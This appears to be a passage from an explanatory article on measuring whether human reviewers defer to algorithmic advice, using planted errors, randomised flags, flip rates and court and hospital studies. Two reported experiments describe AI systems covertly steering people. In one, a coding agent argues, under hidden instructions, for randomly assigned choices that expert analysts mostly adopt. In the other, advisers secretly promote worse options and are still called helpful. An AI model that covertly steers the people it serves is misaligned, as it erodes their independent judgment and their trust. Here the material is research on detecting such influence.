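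Catching a planted error is good evidence that the caseworker assessed the claim. A miss is harder to interpret, because the caseworker may have skipped the file, read it and deferred to the algorithm's output, or misread it for unrelated reasons. The office can estimate how often caseworkers would misread the claims anyway by giving the same claims to other caseworkers with the output hidden. If 15% of them get the claims wrong, compared with 25% of those who see the wrong output, the output accounts for about 10 of those 25 percentage points.

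### Airports and crime laboratories

Airports have planted errors on a large scale. Threat Image Projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. The machine also alerts screeners when they miss a projected item (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

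*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million threat image projection (TIP) tests, in which a screening machine projects an image of a prohibited item into a bag. Over four years, 728 screeners at a European airport took the tests. The target was to project an item into 2.9% of bags. The paper compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected items also caught more real ones. The odds of catching a real item rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones.

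Buser and colleagues also worked out how many tests it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. If a test has reliability *r*, a version *k* times as long has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

About 100 projected items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. By the formula, 200 items would give 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a result has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. In the last six months of the data, screeners needed 189 items to reach 0.7, because most screeners were catching nearly everything and their scores had become too similar.

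Crime laboratories use made-up cases. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center has done this since 2015. Staff from a separate quality division invent a suspect and an offence, prepare evidence such as blood with a known alcohol level, and send it through the police property room like any other evidence. Their target is for 5% of each section's monthly cases to be invented.

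By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these cases, and the laboratory judged every result satisfactory. With no failures in 901 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. One drugs case also exposed a fault that these results don't reflect. A supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, so the request was cancelled. The laboratory then added a third check.

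The results of a blind test depend on which answers count as satisfactory. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 Houston cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But they answered "inconclusive" for 74% of the pairs from different guns and 31% of the pairs from the same gun. The laboratory accepted these answers as satisfactory, partly because it had deliberately included poor evidence. A benefits office would face the same choice if a caseworker referred a planted error to a colleague, and it should decide whether a referral counts as a catch before it sees the results.

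Houston already had to give its analysts declared tests to keep its accreditation. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on samples they knew were tests. An office that tells its reviewers which claims are tests will therefore probably underestimate their error rate.

Neither programme was designed to measure whether people defer to an algorithm. The airport's X-ray machines had no automatic explosive detection, so the screeners had no output to follow. The programmes are evidence that an organisation can run such tests for years without stopping its normal work.

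### The UK regulator's mystery shopper

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, suggests something similar for reviewers of AI decisions. Its *Human review* lists "mystery shopping exercises" as an option to consider, not as a step it expects organisations to take. It describes these as exercises where "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI".

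Taken literally, this means reviewers get the misleading information only if they disagree with the AI. The exercise would then test whether reviewers stick to an objection under pressure. It would never test those who rubber-stamp every output, because they never disagree.

The regulator may have meant a planted-error test, in which organisations supply misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees. But the option appears under a measure to stop reviewers from introducing errors into the AI's future decisions, and the literal reading fits that aim reasonably well. To detect rubber-stamping, an organisation has to plant the error before the reviewer responds.

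### Scoring catches and false alarms

A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a caseworker who rejects every output catches every planted error. The signal-detection measures that Howard and colleagues used for face matching combine both rates. Here the catch rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs the caseworker rejects, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct outputs they reject. The conversion *z* is the same as before.

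Suppose a caseworker catches 45 of 60 planted errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs. Then *H* is 0.75, *F* is 0.05, and

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) = 0.67 - (-1.64) \approx 2.3$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.67 - 1.64) \approx 0.49$$

Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the caseworker tells wrong outputs from correct ones, and is zero for someone who rejects both equally often. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence they need before rejecting an output, and a positive value means they lean towards approving. With only 60 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is roughly 63% to 84%. A caseworker who caught 7 out of 10 would have an interval from 40% to 89%, which is too wide to justify any action against them.

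Caseworkers with the same sensitivity can have very different effects on an office. The last column of this table assumes that the software is right on 95% of claims, that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, and that rejecting an output reverses the decision:

| Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | *d′* | *c* | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 1.6% | 2.3 | 0.98 | 96.3% |
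| 75% | 5% | 2.3 | 0.49 | 94.0% |
| 90% | 15% | 2.3 | −0.12 | 85.3% |

The caseworker who catches the most errors lowers accuracy the most, because they also overturn correct outputs, which outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Even the caseworker in the middle row leaves the office slightly less accurate than if they had approved everything. Rewarding staff only for catching errors would encourage them to overturn more outputs, including correct ones.

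In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1 and a *c* of about 0.7. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points on the rating scale, but only 29% of those off by two. So a manager can raise or lower the catch rate by planting more or less obvious errors.

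In that experiment, an expert caught an error by giving the AI's rating a low score for agreement. The experts revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when its rating was a planted error (21%). Reviewers can notice a problem without acting on it, so a benefits office should score the caseworker's final decision as well as any doubts they express.

### Doctors given wrong advice

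Medical researchers have run the most informative experiments on reviewers who see a wrong output. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

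Experience protected readers more in a later, smaller experiment. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Thirty readings per group are too few to conclude that the AI's errors don't influence experts.

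Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

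Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores average all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. The comparison group let the researchers separate the effect of the wrong advice from the difficulty of the cases, which they couldn't do from a catch rate alone.

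Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was again deliberately wrong in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light rating its advice for each case. The traffic light was based on the average rating from three other language models. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

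Accuracy improved, but the physicians may not have judged more independently. A physician who sees a red light and rejects the advice could be following the three other models. If those models make the same mistake as the first, the light will be green and the physician will get no warning of the error. The trial also tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) examines a different failure, in which the AI is wrong throughout and the evidence against it builds up. It reports two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether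 the patient recovered.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug that works:** patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
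| **Drug that works:** effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Useless drug:** patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| **Useless drug:** effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and, after 60 patients, still believed them, partly because their own choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients in the "highly sensitive" group, which left about three untreated patients for comparison. They could still have compared the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered equally often, but most physicians apparently did not.

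Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI could be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing else about a disease. Their physicians had no medical histories, and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. The finding is more worrying for an office that relies on caseworkers to notice when its software has deteriorated. The finding is consistent with *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, in which only 12.5% of 48 physicians reported noticing that an AI had become less reliable.

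Other experiments find that doctors follow bad advice, but Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) describes one in which physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to it more. Because results vary with the task, the reader's experience and how obvious the error is, an office has to measure its own catch rate instead of using a hospital's.

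### Rare errors are easier to miss

In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in Qazi and colleagues' trials, half of the cases had wrong advice. Most working software is wrong much less often, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A test with many planted errors could therefore make reviewers look far more vigilant than they are in ordinary work.

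*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) also found the effect outside the laboratory, among people labelling data for AI systems. As targets became more common, they missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. In one part of the study, where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Combining more people's judgments did not help there, because most people made the same mistake.

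Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that rarity mainly changes the criterion and has much less effect on sensitivity. People can still tell a target from a non-target, but they want more evidence before they report one. In the table of caseworkers above, this moves them from a lower row to a higher one. The shift makes sense for overall accuracy, since most objections to a highly accurate algorithm would be mistaken, but it is bad for the few claimants whose outputs are wrong.

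Planting few errors keeps the share of wrong outputs close to its usual level. If the software is wrong on 5% of claims and the office adds 20 planted errors to every 1,000 real claims, the share rises only to about 7%. But a caseworker who reviews 150 claims a week would see only three planted errors a week, and would take 20 weeks to see 60. The office as a whole would reach that number much sooner, so it can learn how well its review works long before it can fairly judge any one caseworker.

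This reply fails for very accurate software. If only one output in 1,000 is wrong, the same 20 planted errors make wrong outputs about 20 times as common. The problem is extreme at airports, because nearly every bomb a screener sees is a planted image.

Airports treat the extra threats that planting creates as an advantage, since seeing more threats may keep screeners alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. They then added extra displays with feedback. Half of these contained a T for one group, and all of them did for the other. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. A follow-up suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback.

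However, the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Planting back-pay errors might therefore help caseworkers catch those errors but do little to help them notice undocumented hardship. It may also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and that only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection, but it also increased false alarms.

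If planting errors makes reviewers more alert, the measured catch rate applies only while the office is planting them. An office that runs the test for three months and then stops can't assume that its caseworkers will keep catching errors at the same rate.

### Test cases that look like tests

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test items. Houston's analysts identified 51 of the 901 completed cases as tests. The clues included forms with handwriting that seemed too neat to be a police officer's and blood kits with consecutive case numbers. One examiner correctly suspected a test because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun.

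The laboratory responded by giving a Starbucks gift card to analysts who correctly identify a test and explain how they knew. Those who mistake a real case for a test pay a dollar. The quality division then fixes whatever gave the test away, in one instance by having staff write with their other hand. The laboratory still can't tell how many tests analysts recognised without saying so, and the scheme may encourage them to hunt for fakes. A benefits office could adopt the same scheme and calculate its catch rate with and without the claims that caseworkers had identified as tests.

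Flawed test items do not necessarily ruin the results. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners examine 600 TIP images. About one in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the other items in the tray. They estimated that removing this misalignment would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

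Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones, even when nobody recognises them as tests. Screeners caught a smaller share of the real items that people carried through the checkpoint than of the projected ones, which Buser and colleagues read as a possible sign that TIP is not perfectly realistic. The office's best source of realistic errors is its own history of wrong outputs, but that history includes only errors that someone noticed, and the others may be harder to catch. The catch rate is therefore safest for comparing teams or tracking changes over time, using errors of similar difficulty. A low rate is also a warning, because caseworkers who miss half of the easy errors are unlikely to catch the hard ones.

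### The cost of deceiving staff

Planting errors requires managers to deceive their staff, which could damage trust, but the deception can be limited. Screeners at the European airport knew that TIP was monitoring them, and Houston's analysts knew about the programme, but neither group knew which items were tests. An office can also promise not to discipline anyone for a single miss, which would be justified anyway because estimates from small samples have wide intervals.

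People outside the office need protection too. Houston's laboratory invents suspects and uses fingerprints from staff volunteers, which it registers under false names in a local database. It limits these tests to property and other non-violent crimes because its examiners search prints from those cases only locally, which keeps the fakes out of state and federal records. Police officers agreed to let the laboratory submit requests in their names, and it notifies them each time so they don't give the test away. In a benefits office, the worst accident would be a planted refusal that reached a real claimant, so the test file should contain no working address or payment details.

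Houston spent almost $29,000 on toxicology supplies for these tests in 2018, though most other sections spent a few hundred dollars or less. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff to run such a programme. A benefits office with electronic files would not need such supplies. At 15 minutes each, 20 planted errors a week would take five hours of caseworkers' time, plus the time to prepare them and to review test claims with correct outputs. Claimants in the queue would wait slightly longer as a result.

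## Varying the algorithm's advice to measure how far it moves decisions

The most direct test of a reviewer's independence is to randomly vary the algorithm's advice on the same case and see whether the decision changes with it. Unlike planting errors, this works even for claims where the office doesn't already know the right answer.

Suppose the benefits office takes 400 closed claims that could reasonably go either way and tosses a coin for each. On heads the claim gets a flag, and on tails it doesn't. Caseworkers then refuse 80% of the flagged claims and 30% of the unflagged ones. Only chance separates the two groups, so the flag must account for the gap of 50 percentage points, give or take about 8 points of sampling error. This gap is the flip rate:

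$$f = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{flag}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{no flag})$$

The flip rate is zero for a caseworker who ignores the algorithm's output and 100 percentage points for one who always copies it. If a caseworker copies the output on some claims and ignores it on the rest, the flip rate equals the share of claims on which they copy it. Override records could give that share only if combined with blind second readings.

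Researchers often report the share of decisions that follow the output instead. If half the claims get a flag, a caseworker follows the output by refusing flagged claims and paying unflagged ones, so

$$\text{share following} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{flag}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,1 - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{no flag})\,] = \frac{1+f}{2}$$

If cases are split evenly between flagged and unflagged, a flip rate of 50 points means that 75% of decisions match the algorithm's output. The 75% figure overstates the algorithm's influence, because a caseworker who never looked at the flag would still match it half the time. The conversion doesn't hold when flags and refusals are both rare, because chance agreement is then higher.

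### Fifty analysts and a coin

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) ran this test for Anthropic on people using its coding agent, Claude Code. They recruited 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. Each analyst assessed a farm advisory service for a fictional cooperative, whose board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4% and otherwise end it.

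The board had not defined productivity, so the analysts had to choose between crop yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost. They also had to decide which statistical method to use, whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership, and whether to give large farms more weight. Each choice was between two defensible options and could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

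For each of these four decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. It could not falsify data or conceal results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin toss.

They went with the agent's option 86% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of 72 points. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives a 95% interval of 60 to 83 points and a breakdown by decision in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026). The last column here applies the formula above to that breakdown:

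| Decision | Followed the agent | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | 92% | 84 points |
| Weight given to large farms | 90% | 80 points |
| Statistical method | 82% | 64 points |
| Which farms to cover | 81% | 62 points |

A flip rate can't identify which decisions the agent changed, but it does limit how many. If no analyst reacted against the agent, 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently. If some did, the share that followed the agent must be higher to produce the same average, up to 86%.

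By the same measure, the labels in Howard and colleagues' face-matching experiment had a flip rate of only 6 to 8 points. The volunteers in that experiment could compare the two photographs, and the labels came without arguments. The analysts had to answer questions that the data could not settle, and the agent they worked with argued for its position.

Many of the analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to overturn. According to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

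In 38 cases, an analyst had already taken a side. Analysts switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed, compared with 6% where it agreed. The sample is small, but the comparison is fair because a coin flip determined whether the agent would disagree. 新智元 reports that one analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent then argued for a different choice on two of the decisions, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line.

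### Influence that enters before the final decision

The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. Herdağdelen and colleagues report the difference as 17 points after rounding, and chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. They also tested whether the agent could lead analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support. The effect was 23 points, but this could also be due to chance.

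By that stage little was left to decide, because the estimate had either cleared the board's threshold or missed it. The agent had already influenced the choices behind the estimate. Its randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the flip rate.

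An office that randomised only the last step could miss most of the software's influence on decisions. Suppose the software adds up a claimant's income, and the caseworker compares the total with the legal limit. A random flag might hardly affect the decision, because the total determines it. But the total depends on whether the software counted two years of back pay as regular income, so the office would have to vary the total as well.

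### What the analysts remembered

Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice without access to their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. While 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Average confidence on a 100-point scale was 71 among those who had followed the agent on all four decisions and 73 among the others.

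The questionnaire asked the analysts why they had chosen one option over the other, which prompts people to give their reasons but not where those reasons came from. An analyst who found an argument convincing could honestly give it without naming its source. A manager reading that explanation can't tell whether the analyst worked out the reasons or adopted them. Stephen Turner, a data scientist, concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

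### Limits, and fewer serious mistakes

The main reason not to apply the 72 points to ordinary work is that the agent had hidden instructions. Without them, an agent might mention both options or argue less persistently, but it would still favour some options. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Such an agent could nudge analysts in different organisations the same way, and a reader might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

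The experiment also used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against choosing an analysis to suit the results. Such choices are unlikely to explain an effect this large, but they could more easily explain the smaller effects on the final recommendation. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the influence. With 50 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

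Graders also found serious flaws in the work of 3 of the 50 analysts who used the agent, compared with 6 of another 11 who worked without AI. The analysts with the agent took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for the others. But the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the rest in skill or habits.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task down and check the agent's work. Using an agent could still prevent many mistakes, even if handing it too much causes others.

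### A judge with and without a risk score

The analysts' recommendations affected nobody, but researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested algorithmic advice in real criminal cases. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a written promise to return to court. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court or be arrested again. The researchers had every case scored and randomly chose whether to show the judge the result. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

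Measuring whether the decisions became more accurate is harder. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) counts a decision as correct if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, or releases someone who would not have. This measure is subject to the selective labels problem, because the court learns how people behave on ordinary release only if the judge releases them.

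Random assignment gets round this problem. Here is how, with invented figures for two groups of 1,000 cases:

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no further trouble | 640 | 630 |
| Released, missed court or arrested again | 160 | 150 |
| Cash bail required | 200 | 220 |

Chance formed the groups, so each should contain about the same number of people who would cause trouble if released. If 10 fewer of them appear among those released in the second group, 10 more must be among those who had to post bail. The same reasoning applies to people who would cause no trouble. The score therefore led the judge to prevent 10 more bad releases and to require bail needlessly from 10 more people. In general,

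$$\text{change in errors} = \Delta(\text{released, trouble}) - \Delta(\text{released, no trouble})$$

which here is −10 − (−10) = 0. The court can observe both terms. The method assumes that showing the judge a score affects a defendant's later behaviour only through the bail decision, which is plausible if defendants don't know whether the judge saw it.

The algorithm alone is harder to assess because it might release people from whom the judge required bail, and no one observed how they would have behaved without it. Suppose it would release 50 such people and require bail from 200 whom the judge released, 40 of whom went on to cause trouble. Requiring bail from those 200 would prevent 40 errors and create 160. Overall, the algorithm would make 70 more errors than the judge if the other 50 would all have behaved well, and 170 more if they would all have caused trouble, so the judge does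 better whatever the missing outcomes are.

In the real trial, the score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made them less accurate. These results give equal weight to two kinds of error, unnecessary bail and missed hearings. A court that cared more about one than the other could rank the three arrangements differently.

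The trial doesn't give a flip rate, because the researchers varied whether the judge saw the score but didn't change the score itself. If the judge and the score would have agreed on 70% of cases anyway, even a judge who always followed the score would change only 30% of decisions. If half of those changes were towards bail and half towards release, the overall bail rate would stay the same. A better measure of influence is whether the judge agreed with the score more often when it was visible. The cases with hidden scores make this comparison possible because they show how often the judge agreed with the score without seeing it, which an ordinary office doesn't know.

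The court evidence comes from only one judge in one county, but *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on pretrial and sentencing decisions and also finds that algorithmic aids have had modest effects at most. Judges decide the same kind of case every day and have settled views about it, and they receive a score with no argument for it. The analysts were new to farming, and their agent could respond to them. Either difference could explain why the agent had so much more influence, but no experiment has tested them separately.

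### When the scores were wrong by accident

A software fault can also change an algorithm's output for reasons unrelated to the case. This happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county's screening tool uses public records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip investigating some high-scoring reports.

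Because of the fault, some inputs were miscalculated, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the scores the tool should have shown. Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

In a hypothetical example, staff investigate 70% of reports that correctly score 15 and 40% of those that correctly score 8. Some other reports should have scored 15 but were shown as 8. Staff who ignore the score should still investigate 70% of these reports, while staff who rely only on the score should investigate 40%. If staff investigated 60%, the wrong score would have moved their decisions a third of the way from 70% to 40%.

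According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the miscalculated inputs concerned families' earlier contact with the welfare system, and the screeners could look up the correct history. They also had the caller's account, whereas participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had only the model's own inputs.

Screeners who assessed each report from the records would disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones, even if they never noticed a fault in the tool. Independent assessment should produce this pattern. The pattern is less reassuring about maintenance, since people can work around a fault without reporting it.

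The fault did not affect reports at random. Families with long histories in the records may have been more likely to get a wrong score, and staff may treat such families differently whatever the score. Comparing reports with the same corrected score reduces this problem but does not remove it. The study is good evidence that experienced staff with their own information can resist some wrong scores, but weaker evidence of how many they resist. Whether their overrides also narrowed racial disparities is a separate question.

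### Cases on either side of a cut-off

Many tools turn a continuous score into categories, which creates a natural experiment at each boundary. If the benefits software flags every claim with a risk above 0.70, claims at 0.69 and 0.71 are almost identical, but only one carries a flag. Suppose caseworkers refuse 35% of claims just below the line and 75% of those just above it. The jump of 40 points estimates the flip rate for claims near the line. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design:

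$$\text{jump} = \lim_{s \downarrow 0.70} P(\text{refuse} \mid s) \; - \; \lim_{s \uparrow 0.70} P(\text{refuse} \mid s)$$

In *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018), the economist Bo Cowgill compared defendants in Broward County, Florida, whose COMPAS scores fell just above or just below the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk. Those just above a cut-off spent longer in jail before trial than those just below it, although their scores were nearly the same. The risk category itself evidently influenced the courts.

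This design needs no deception and no change to anyone's case, since the office can use its existing records. But it fails if staff can change which side of the boundary a case falls on. In Poland, job-centre staff could in principle change an answer on the form to get a different category, so jobseekers just above and just below a boundary might have differed in ways the staff knew about. The design also fails if something else changes at the boundary, such as which caseworker gets the file. Even when it works, it measures the algorithm's influence only on borderline cases, where a reviewer has the least reason to resist the advice.

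A jump is easiest to criticise when the caseworker can see the exact score. The label "high risk" then adds nothing, and claims that score 0.69 and 0.71 should get nearly the same treatment. A jump is more reasonable if the caseworker sees only the flag, because flagged claims are riskier on average and the caseworker doesn't know that this one barely qualified. The office could reduce the jump by showing the score or marking borderline flags as uncertain.

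### Poor review or justified trust?

A high flip rate proves that reviewers are not independent, but a good reviewer may have one. Suppose a caseworker reads a file and is 90% sure that the claimant qualifies, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of paying. The software is right 95% of the time, both on claims that should be paid and on claims that should be refused, and its errors are unrelated to the caseworker's. It is then 19 times as likely to recommend refusal on a claim that should be refused as on one that should be paid. If it recommends refusal here, the odds become 19 to 9 in favour of refusing, a probability of about 68%. An ideal reasoner would switch to refusing, and would change their mind whenever the software disagreed with them and their own confidence was below 95%.

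A flag set by coin toss contains no information, so following it in the test is a mistake, but the caseworker cannot know that. Likewise, the analysts did not know that their agent's preferences were random, and the agent's arguments were honest. Deferring to a capable assistant on a question with two defensible answers is not obviously careless. But it harms anyone who took the analyst's name as a sign of separate judgment, or who hired two analysts to get two opinions.

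People's satisfaction with advice doesn't show whether their trust in it is justified. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated options for financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers were secretly meant to promote an option designed to be worse. These advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points, yet at least three-quarters of participants called them helpful.

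Low influence can also be a fault. The radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied gave a good algorithm too little weight, and The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) notes that they frequently overrode its confident predictions. The Dane County judge also gave the score little weight, but lost little by doing so because the score did not improve bail decisions.

The office can learn more by calculating the flip rate separately for clear and close claims. Suppose half the claims in a test are clear, meaning that a panel working without the flag agreed on the answer easily:

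| Flip rate, in points | Clear claims | Close claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies half the outputs without reading the file | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Reads every file and follows the output when torn | 5 | 95 | 50 |

The overall rate is the same for both caseworkers, but the first would refuse many people whose files plainly show that they qualify. A high flip rate on clear claims is strong evidence of poor review, while on close claims it may only reflect sensible use of good software. Because the panel has settled the clear claims, a wrong output on one of them is also a planted error, so the office can run both tests at once.

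The comparison needs many claims. If an office gives one caseworker 60 test claims, half of them flagged, the margin of error on the flip rate is more than 20 percentage points either way. A test of that size can distinguish a caseworker who always copies the algorithm from one who never does, but it can't reliably rank the caseworkers on a team.

### Randomising advice in real cases

Varying the advice in closed or invented cases harms no claimant, so these are the obvious place to start, but reviewers may recognise them as tests. Using live cases avoids this problem, but someone could lose their income or freedom as a result.

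Giving deliberately false advice in a live case is very hard to defend unless the office intercepts the decision before it takes effect. Withholding a genuine score, as in Dane County, is easier to justify because the judge never saw a false score and nobody knew before the experiment whether the score would help. An agency that introduces a tool for everyone at once is also experimenting on people, but it learns much less without a comparison group. Defendants could still object that chance affected their treatment by a court they had little practical ability to avoid.

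An office might also randomise the flag only for claims very close to the cut-off. The software has almost no basis for distinguishing a risk of 0.69 from one of 0.71, so randomising there replaces a rule that was already close to arbitrary. But if the flip rate is high, the office will have decided some people's claims at random. With a flip rate of 40 points, for example, flagging half of 100 borderline claims would lead to about 20 more refusals than flagging none. The test is meant to find out whether caseworkers judge independently, so the office can't assume that they do when it defends the test by saying that the flag is only advice and a caseworker makes the decision.

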